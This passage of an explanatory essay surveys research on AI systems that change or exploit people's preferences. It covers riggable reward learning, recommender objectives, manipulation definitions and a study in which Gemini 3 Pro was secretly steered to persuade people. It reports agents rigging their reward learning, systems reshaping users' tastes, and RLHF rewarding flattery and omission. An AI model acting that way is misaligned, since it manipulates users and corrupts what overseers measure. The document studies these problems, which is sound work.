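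They call such a learning process *riggable*. To define this, let $h_n$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $e(h_n)$ be the reward function it ends up with after that history (or the average, if it remains unsure). The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\;e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent might follow, where $\xi$ is its prior over the environments it might be in. This is the averaging property again, with the added demand that it hold whatever the agent does.

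An agent can still cheat within these rules. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it will play white or black at chess, and it normally gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with the goal "white wins", so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap.

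The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's actions can only reveal it. If the child knows that her parents agree but not what they think, she can find out by asking either of them. If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, asking is unriggable. But the child can still influence the result, because when her parents disagree, her career depends on whom she asks.

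Both conditions depend on the prior $\xi$, and the AI in the heroin example would satisfy both under its own prior. Once it has learned how people react, it is certain of the person's preference whatever it does, so no action could influence its conclusion. The conditions protect her only if the AI's model already allows for the possibility that heroin changes what she wants.

An assistant that takes its goal from whatever the woman says she likes at the end of the month is riggable, because giving her the trial scores 1 and withholding it scores 0. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The assistant could, for example, aim at what she would have said if nobody had given her a trial. It would then have no reason to offer her this one, or to introduce her to anything else she would have to learn to like.

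### Two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of people who regret the time they spend online. It introduces the model with an example in which you are at a party and, before you know it, have eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of you. Your host might conclude that you love chips and refill the bowl, when you were hoping he would take it away.

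Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having a reflective self and an impulsive one. The reflective self gets an average value of $v$ from each post and gives up $W$ by not doing something else. After each post, it still wants more with probability $q$. A post hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, called the *moreishness* of the content. When that happens, the user moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

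A visit therefore has two phases. Until the reflective self is done, she reads $1/(1-q)$ posts on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that she keeps reading only as long as she keeps getting hooked, which adds $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, each costing her $W$. Her average payoff and the average length of her visit are

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

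If the payoff would be negative, she stays away.

The platform in this model aims to make her happy but can observe only how long she stays. Here is what happens as it makes its content more moreish, with $W=1$, $v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Average posts per visit | Average payoff to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
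| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees the user's visits get steadily longer until she suddenly quits. If it had instead improved its content so that $q$ rose to 0.93, her visits would also have lengthened to about 14 posts, but her payoff would have been 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these two changes apart from the length of her visits.

Moreish content can be good for her if it is also better. With $v=1.5+0.4p$, her payoff peaks at 6 when $p=0.5$. Her visits keep getting longer until $p$ is about 0.9, when they average nearly 19 posts and her payoff is back to 0.

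The reflective self correctly anticipates what will happen if she visits, so on average she does no worse than she would without the platform. The platform takes away everything she gained from it, like the manufacturer who designed the supplement's test. A user who underestimated her own weakness could do much worse. For example, if she visited when $p$ was 0.9, she would lose 4 on average.

*Present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, can similarly make a person's choices conflict without any change in her tastes. Suppose the supplement now comes as a sweet that gives her 6 dollars' worth of pleasure on the day she buys it, and she pays 10 dollars a month later. She counts everything in the future at half its value. If the seller asks her a week ahead, the deal is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 dollars to her, and she says no. If he asks her on the day, it is worth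 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 dollar, and she says yes, so a seller who knows about her bias will wait until then to ask.

Carroll and colleagues recount that in 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described two defences for a person who expects her preferences to change. She can bind herself in advance, as a shopper might by deleting a shop's app, or she can make only plans that she knows she will keep.

Models like these make it easy to define manipulation as serving a preference that a person acts on but wouldn't endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so the pleasures of the impulsive self count for nothing in her welfare. That is reasonable for potato chips, but it is harder to defend when a person has different preferences at different times and would stand by each of them.

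### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows which preferences to trust. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. At each step, an AI system observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. They add the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ to this model, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates what happens.

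The result is a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, with states $S$, cognitive states $\Theta$, actions $A$, a transition rule and a family of reward functions:

$$\langle S,\;\Theta,\;A,\;T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\;R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\rangle$$

The AI's action $a_t$ affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, so one can ask how a person would rate an event from a state of mind she isn't in.

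In the simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each step in which it does nothing at 10 and each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories at −100, including steps after he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then he values being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If it stops, his original preferences return. The totals over five steps are as follows.

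| | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Bob as he is now | 50 | −500 |
| Rated by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −500 | 500 |
| Each step rated by Bob as he is at that step | 50 | 300 |

No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. The system's designer has to decide which ratings count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Some of the failures in the table below come from a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and hate being one.

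| Objective | Whose ratings count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Does the same, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Still makes Derek a poet |
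| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave her cognitive state to develop as it would have without it | Usually does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the present step only | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
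| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Often does nothing |

The initial-reward objective can lead an AI system to change a person's preferences, even though the system ignores all later preferences. In the example, Derek initially wants to be a poet, but becoming one changes what he wants. He rates his new life at −10 per step, yet the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his initial preferences.

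Making the system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It can stop the system from showing Bob conspiracies, since doing so loses 100 reward at first and, under real-time reward, is worthwhile only if there are at least three steps. But it can also encourage clickbait, which gets a high rating today and leaves the reader disillusioned. A system that looks one step ahead uses clickbait, while one that looks further mostly doesn't. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

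Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table themselves. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as highly as it rates doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Among such policies, the system must pick one for which no alternative is better for one state of mind without being worse for another. This is a strict form of a test that Carroll and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggests that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after.

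By this standard the free trial fails, because the woman's old self rates the purchase that follows at −2. If the manufacturer also took 2 dollars off the price, the trial would pass, because her old self would rate the purchase at 0 and her new self would rate it at 3. So the rule allows some influence, but it gives every version of a person an equal veto, including the version of Bob who is a conspiracy theorist.

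Carroll and colleagues also argue that developers have already chosen among these objectives without meaning to. A recommender that learns from clicks is trained on the user's preferences at the time of each click, which is roughly real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, so an AI system can score well by persuading them through flattery, an authoritative manner or omission. These are analogies between training methods and idealised objectives, and Carroll and colleagues didn't test them on real people.

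### Whether the numbers could settle it

The eight objectives fail in different cases, and the example of Diana makes it doubtful that a ninth would get everything right. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates nudges at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

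Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the states, rewards and transitions can give both answers. One can object that a good model would include whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could express all the morally relevant facts as rewards, and they think a learning algorithm could easily come up with similar numbers for both cases.

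Putting $\theta$ into the state and using one big reward function doesn't help. Stigler and Becker did the same with consumption capital, and Carroll and colleagues prove that it is always possible, because once the designer has picked an objective, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function can represent it. If the single function rates each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, it is real-time reward, and maximizing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it doesn't, somebody still has to decide what reward it assigns in his case.

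A defender of real-time reward could say that perhaps the system should convert Bob, since, if the ratings are accurate, five steps of conspiracies are worth 300 to him and five steps of peace only 50. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument has to add up utility over time and compare the ratings of two different selves, and philosophers dispute both. Letting the present Bob rate conversion at −1,000, to reflect how much of his future is at stake, would not protect him either. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

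All of this assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but it often doesn't. A social media site has to show its users something, and what counts as influence depends on whether the neutral choice is the newest posts, random posts or no site at all.

### Counsel and manipulation

The same difficulty appears in later work on AI systems that people can correct. The recent essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* finds no principled way in the alignment literature to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, both of which can change what a person wants.

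One proposal, which the essay attributes to Max Harms, compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. This resembles the natural baseline in Carroll and colleagues' work, and Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. The essay's objection is broader, since even a plain fact can change what someone is trying to do. For example, a woman who learns that the factory making her supplement pollutes a river may stop wanting the supplement.

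The comparison could instead be with what the person would conclude if she had unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. An AI would then be giving counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion, and manipulating her if it moved her away from it. According to the essay, this idea is worth exploring, but it is unclear how to train a system to have such an abstract aim.

Another idea is to build an AI that supplies relevant information but is indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. This comes closest to how people ordinarily judge manipulation, and it would rule out the manufacturer's free trial. But someone who explains a difficult, unfamiliar idea well has to care whether the listener understands it, notice where she is confused, and try another approach. Since beliefs affect desires, he is also steering what she wants. The essay's main hope for advanced AI is that it will work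 out important truths and explain them to us, so the essay rejects indifference as well.

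## How the chosen human model decides what counts as manipulation

The woman considering the supplement has dealt with a seller who tells every customer that her test came back positive, an honest laboratory whose test is too weak to act on, and a manufacturer whose free trial makes people enjoy the product. Whether each of them harmed her depended on what sort of person the example assumed she was. For each version of her, the table below gives her average payoff in dollars, calculated with the true probabilities, if nobody approaches her and then after each act on its own. Apart from the failing in the left-hand column, she knows how each message came about, reasons correctly, picks the best action and keeps the same tastes.

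| Model of the woman | Nobody approaches her | Empty claim | Weak honest test | Free trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-rational | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategically naive | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreacts to evidence | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Boltzmann chooser, β = 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| Tastes change | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 by her old tastes, +1 by her new ones |

The empty claim hurts only the naive buyer, who believes it. The overreactor exaggerates evidence, but she knows that the seller says the same thing to everyone, so his claim gives her no evidence to exaggerate. The weak test hurts only the overreactor, and it helps the Boltzmann chooser. Without the test, the Boltzmann chooser buys a supplement that she knows is a bad bet 27% of the time, which leaves her worse off than the others. With the test, she buys it 39% of the time after a positive result and 19% of the time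 after a negative one. She buys slightly more often overall, but more of her purchases come when the supplement is more likely to work.

Suppose a consumer protection agency wants to forbid whatever leaves this woman worse off. If its economists model her as naive, it will ban the seller's claim and leave the laboratory alone. If they model her as an overreactor, it will ban an honest test and allow a lie. If they use the Boltzmann model, it might pay the laboratory to test more people. It can't decide about the free trial until someone chooses whether to judge her welfare by her old tastes or her new ones. If the economists assume she is Bayesian-rational, the agency will have nothing to forbid.

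Real people can have several of these failings at once, and the effects don't just add up. A naive Boltzmann chooser who hears the empty claim expects to gain 2.80 dollars by buying, so she buys 80% of the time and loses an average of 1.60 dollars. The claim costs her 1.07 dollars, about half of what it costs a naive buyer who never slips, because she would make some of the bad purchases without the claim and still avoids others by accident after hearing it.

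### Reading the model off her behaviour

The agency may not be able to tell which model is right by watching what she buys. Suppose she never buys without a test, always buys after a positive result from the weak laboratory and never buys after a negative one. The overreactor behaves like this, but so would a Bayesian-rational woman who got 23 dollars' worth of benefit, instead of 20, from a supplement that worked. Her expected payoff from buying would be −0.80 dollars without a test, +0.45 after a positive result and −1.79 after a negative one. On average, the test costs the overreactor 40 cents and gains this woman 20 cents, but the agency could not tell which of the two it was watching because they make the same purchases.

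Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns her wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only her policy $\pi = p(R)$. Many pairs of $p$ and $R$, some of them absurd, give the same policy.

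| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Always picks the best action by her own standards |
| To do anything except what she does | Always picks the worst action by her own standards |
| Nothing at all | Does what she does regardless of what she wants |

Each of these pairs fits everything she has done and will ever do, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. The differences between them matter because a helpful system would leave the first of the three women alone, interfere with everything the second did, and have no reason to do anything for the third.

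Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain a description of that behaviour. The absurd pairs contain little else, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. The true pair would have to list her values and her biases separately, so it is probably more complex. Simplicity also can't distinguish a pair from its mirror image, in which her wants have the opposite sign and her planner reverses the sign, then works as before. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the program.

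They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference, and that behaviour alone doesn't supply them. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post about how to direct an AI system towards human values, describes Armstrong's argument as covering beliefs as well as values. Beliefs matter for the woman with the weak test because a third possibility is that she is a Bayesian who started with a probability of 0.46 that the supplement would work. In that case, she would also buy only after a positive result.

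Even given the theorem, some assumptions are better than others. Almost everyone would reject the assumption that the woman always picks what she likes least. To tell whether she overreacted or likes the supplement more, the agency could ask her how likely she now thinks it is to work. If she says 60%, she has overreacted, and if she says 45%, she probably values it more highly. Jin and colleagues similarly asked people in their experiment what they thought silent senders were hiding. Relying on the woman's answer assumes that it expresses her belief, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from her purchases. So the agency can't use sales figures to refute the manufacturer's lawyer if he says that she just likes the supplement.

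### Which of her choices is the mistake

In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for the students who already had one.

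Suppose a shop sends people a free mug and offers them 5 dollars to return it. A typical recipient keeps hers. Owners value the mug at 7.12 dollars, so by their valuation she is 2.12 dollars better off than if she had taken the money. Choosers, who pick between a mug and money without owning the mug first, value it at 3.12 dollars, so by their valuation she is 1.88 dollars worse off. The difference looks irrational, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it doesn't tell us whether 7.12 is too high or 3.12 is too low.

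They give a similar example in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, regardless of the delivery time. A company could therefore sell more chocolate bars by taking orders at four o'clock. Whether it would be exploiting a mistake depends on whether the workers' real preference is the one they have after lunch.

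Many behavioural economists respond to such cases with what Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These economists don't think people are rational, but they still measure a person's losses by what a rational version of her would want.

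Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as an inner rational agent, who knows what is good for her, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes the errors. But nobody has described the inner agent's psychology or explained how she would arrive at a price for a mug. Rules of consistency don't supply that price. In their example, many people choose a guaranteed $500,000 over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, a 1% chance of nothing, and an 89% chance of $500,000. The same people then prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory requires them to change one of these choices, but changing either one would satisfy it.

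The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended preference purification as a way of measuring welfare but had serious reservations about using it to justify nudges. After he responded to their criticism, Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticized. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who uses only the structural kind can ask what a coherent set of preferences for this person would look like without supposing that a rational agent inside her already has them. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone would still let the mug be worth 3.12 dollars or 7.12, so an economist needs some further reason to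 choose.

Infante and colleagues do accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needed to has made a mistake, because the options have an objective ranking that doesn't depend on her judgment.

The models in the table differ in how close they come to this case. Given the 0.4 prior and the laboratory's error rates, a positive result justifies a probability of 0.45, whatever the woman wants. Showing that she overreacted therefore requires evidence about her beliefs, but no theory of her true self. The same is true of the naive buyer, whose mistake is about what the seller does. The other two models require a view about what the woman really wants. A Boltzmann chooser who buys the supplement against the odds may have slipped, or she may like something about it that the modeller left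 out. After the free trial, the woman's new tastes may be as much her own as her old ones were. An agency could therefore defend a ban on the empty claim more easily than a ban on the trial, even though, judged by her old tastes, she would lose 2 dollars either way.

### What happens to her reasoning

Many philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, without mentioning losses. The difficulty is then deciding how much bypassing counts as manipulation.

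On a strict definition, manipulation has to produce behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine that hypnosis or subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the tactics in its example of Irving and Tonya would then be manipulation, because Tonya can still think while Irving sulks or makes her feel guilty. On a loose definition, manipulation includes every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Michael Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) repeats Robert Noggle's counterexample of a person who dresses up for a job interview, which is neither an argument nor a threat but doesn't seem manipulative.

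One might instead require the influence to be *hidden*, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This covers many of the tricks that advertisers use, but it leaves out nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people almost always notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Klenk adds that a designer applying the idea to AI systems has to decide what must not be hidden from the user. It could be the outcome the system is aiming at, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that a machine wrote the message. If it is the fact that a machine wrote the message, all AI-generated text that isn't disclosed as such would be manipulative.

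These definitions classify the cases differently from the payoffs in the table. The naive buyer reasons correctly from what the seller tells her, so on the strict reading he hasn't manipulated her, although he has taken her money by lying. His lie counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence definition, because she doesn't know that he says it to everyone. The laboratory's conduct doesn't count on either definition, since it hides nothing and the overreactor makes her mistake by herself. The free trial might count on the strict reading if it works like conditioning, even if the woman is glad of the result.

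Klenk compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights, because each one makes some cases visible and leaves others in the dark. He distinguishes two standards for choosing between them. On the narrow standard, a good conception picks out all the cases of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using the conception also matter. A chatbot built to avoid hidden influence will probably differ from one built to avoid social pressure.

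Kenton and colleagues chose a very inclusive definition of manipulation on the practical grounds that a system designed to avoid more kinds of influence should be safer. Klenk replies that designers would then face too many requirements and lose sight of what manipulation is. He thinks nobody yet knows how to weigh practical considerations against accuracy.

### What the sender is trying to do

Other definitions focus on the influencer. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as influence that pursues a goal by means that aren't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. On this view, which he calls the indifference view, a manipulator uses whatever works and doesn't care whether it helps the target see why she should do what he wants.

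On the indifference view, a person can therefore manipulate someone with good arguments. Klenk discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that they will win her the election. She would have used slander if it had worked better. On this view, she is manipulating the voters even if all of them are Bayesian-rational and vote more wisely as a result.

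Klenk judges an influence by its function, and a design can have a function that no particular person intended, so manipulation doesn't require bad intentions. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping people subscribed. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, and it chooses videos regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. Klenk concludes that both are manipulative.

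In the supplement example, the seller who makes the empty claim is a manipulator whoever hears it. He manipulates even the Bayesian-rational woman, or at least tries to, though she ignores him. Whether the laboratory is manipulating people depends on why it uses such a weak test. If it has nothing better, it is only informing them. If it could afford a good test but uses the weak one because overreactors will buy more supplements, it is manipulating them. BigFarm's lawyer is also a manipulator, because she chose the experiment for its effect on the verdict.

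The definition no longer depends on a model of the receiver, but it doesn't show whether anybody was harmed, so the agency would still need the table to decide which manipulators to pursue first. It may also include too much. A shop that cuts its prices picks that method because it works, and it isn't obviously trying to reveal reasons. Klenk admits that the view could label generative AI as manipulative too broadly. He also says that it needs a clearer account of what revealing reasons involves, and suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have used to reveal reasons.

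Other political theorists have weakened Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion so that they also apply to advertisements and government policy. On the revised account, a person influences you without manipulating you if she believes that the reasons she gives you support the conclusion, and if she intends to tell you what is true and relevant without hiding information that bears on her intentions.

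A persuader can give bad reasons, as long as he finds them convincing. If a man urges you to get vaccinated because none of his vaccinated friends has fallen ill, and he thinks this is good evidence, he is persuading you. He would be manipulating you if he knew that it was poor evidence and used it because you would fall for it. His reasons also don't have to determine what he does himself, so a teetotaller can honestly recommend one beer over another. When the UK tax office told late payers, truthfully, that nine out of ten people pay on time, the payment rate rose by 4.5%. On this account, whether the letter was manipulative depends on whether the officials thought that other people paying on time was a reason to pay.

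Arranging a situation usually gives people no reasons, so the account treats most undisclosed nudges as manipulative to some degree. To judge how manipulative a nudge is, you imagine the person responsible having to explain it honestly. A cafeteria manager could say without much embarrassment, "We put the fruit at eye level because you are more likely to choose it there, and we want you to eat healthily." A supermarket manager would be less keen to tell customers that the products at eye level are the ones whose makers paid the most. The manufacturer of the supplement would have to say that he gives people a free trial because they come to like the product, whether or not it works. The agency can therefore assess the trial without deciding which of the woman's tastes are the real ones. But customers' attitudes to such explanations vary from place to place, and some manipulators would feel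 no shame in giving them.

Sincerely passing on a falsehood doesn't count as manipulation under this account either. If a friend believes the seller's claim and repeats it to the woman, the friend hasn't manipulated her, although the woman loses the same 2 dollars. The account's proponents accept this, and say that the seller has manipulated everyone in the chain. An honest laboratory meets both conditions as long as it is open about why it uses the weak test, so it could go on costing the overreactor 40 cents each time without manipulating her.

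### Testing messages by their value to her

Alignment researchers have debated online whether using the value of information could avoid these problems. An AI system would estimate how useful each fact would be to a person, given her beliefs and preferences, and tell her the most useful ones. It wouldn't have to try to give her any particular belief, and manipulating her would mean giving her information that was false or not useful enough.

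The proposal came up in a discussion about whether manipulation differs from explanation. A knowledgeable person who explains something simplifies it, leaves things out and stresses whatever will help. A clever manipulator does the same and may say nothing false. The main difference seems to be whether the listener understands the matter better afterwards. But a system rewarded for improving the listener's understanding has an incentive to produce a particular state of mind, which is how the worry about manipulation started. Defenders of the distinction replied that teachers manage to measure understanding. Critics answered that some religious groups see secular teaching as indoctrination, so people need some of their own values even to judge understanding.

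Critics also objected to using the value of information as a test for manipulation. If you tell someone that an old friend has died, and she can do nothing about it, the news isn't useful and only makes her sad, but you haven't manipulated her. The test also needs a threshold for "useful enough", but manipulation seems to be a different kind of act from informing, not a less useful version of it.

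The remaining objection is that the value of information is calculated from the receiver's own probabilities, so the naive buyer would judge even the lying seller's message worth hearing. One participant replied that value has to be subjective because it depends on what a person likes. That is true of preferences, but the dispute was about whose probabilities to use. The critic considered measuring the actual change in the receiver's expected payoff instead, but didn't like that definition either.

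*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* offers an explanation of why such attempts keep failing. When we say that Bob manipulated Ahmed, we roughly mean that tracing the causes of Ahmed's action leads back to Bob's free will instead of Ahmed's. This assumes that causes can begin in a person's free will. The better anyone can predict Ahmed, the harder it is to find such a beginning, because everything he wants has causes in his upbringing, surroundings and body. The essay adds that people use "counsel" for influence they approve of and "manipulation" for influence they don't, and that those who are good at influencing others rarely call themselves manipulators.

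If this is right, a more accurate human model may make manipulation harder to define, because it leaves less room for a decision that is simply the person's own. One reader of the essay argued that there must be a solution, because any general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and the processes that work on the parts must somehow avoid taking one another over. Such systems may therefore all find the same natural rule against manipulation, though the reader admits that this doesn't tell us what the rule is.

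### An experiment with 10,101 people

Researchers who want to test AI systems for manipulation can't wait for an agreed definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, investments or health with Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers work at Google DeepMind.

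They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their view, manipulation always involves *process harm*, because it disrespects her as someone who decides for herself. It also causes *outcome harm* if it succeeds and the change is bad for her. They measure the two harms separately.

In the health study, participants picked a concern such as sleep and read about two invented supplements, one that worked quickly but could leave them groggy in the morning, and one that worked more slowly and carried less risk. They rated their preference from 0 to 100. Then some of them exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to favour one product. Others turned over cards with reviews, supposedly from focus groups, that favoured one product. Finally, they rated their preference again, and could give up some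 of their bonus for a trial of the product or ask to speak to a health adviser. In the other studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or decided whether to support a policy, sign a petition and donate to an invented charity.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and one of two sets of instructions. Under *explicit steering*, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under *non-explicit steering*, they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Another language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first model's messages under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

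The effects on people did not follow the same pattern.

| Topic | Model compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened and reversed more opinions, and got more people to sign petitions | No significant difference |
| Finance | Strengthened and reversed more opinions, and got more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened more opinions, with no significant difference otherwise |
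| Health | Explicit steering reversed more opinions, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer than the cards did | Explicit steering reversed more opinions |

People were less likely to change their minds in the model's favour when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in most of the comparisons, so results from one country may not generalize well to another.

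These studies compare the model with a set of cards that were themselves one-sided. The results therefore show how much better the model was at moving people than fixed arguments for the same side, not how much it moved them compared with no information or balanced information. The difference can be large. Suppose that 30% of people change sides after talking to the model, 20% after reading the cards and 5% after being told nothing. The odds ratio, which Akbulut and colleagues use, would be 1.7 against the cards and 8.1 against no information. They note that the cards were unusually persuasive in the health study, which may partly explain why the model did badly there.

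They also acknowledge that their measure of success includes honest persuasion, so it counts a participant who changed her mind because of a good argument the same as one who gave in to fear. They suggest that in finance, people may have learned more by asking questions than by reading cards. A Bayesian-rational participant could have contributed to that result if she found the model's arguments informative.

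Placing the participants in the rows of the table requires knowing whether their new opinions were better or worse than their old ones. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so there was no right answer to compare these opinions with. The researchers had a good reason to make them up, since it would be unethical to harm people to measure manipulation. The tests of outcomes therefore show that people were influenced, but the judgment that some of this influence was manipulative comes from the list of eight tactics. Akbulut and colleagues chose these tactics, after consulting outside experts, as the most important threats to a person's ability to decide for herself. Someone who thought that people mostly misjudge the source of their information, or count the same evidence twice, would have chosen a different list.

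### The legal benchmark in Europe

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't require the provider to intend the distortion.

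So the law compares the person's decision with the one she would have made without the technique, then applies a threshold to the harm. Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold, partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society. A chatbot that made the empty claim would take 2 dollars from each naive buyer, which is hardly a significant harm to any one of them. If a chatbot ran the free trial instead, a court would first have to decide whether the woman was harmed at all by a purchase she now enjoys.
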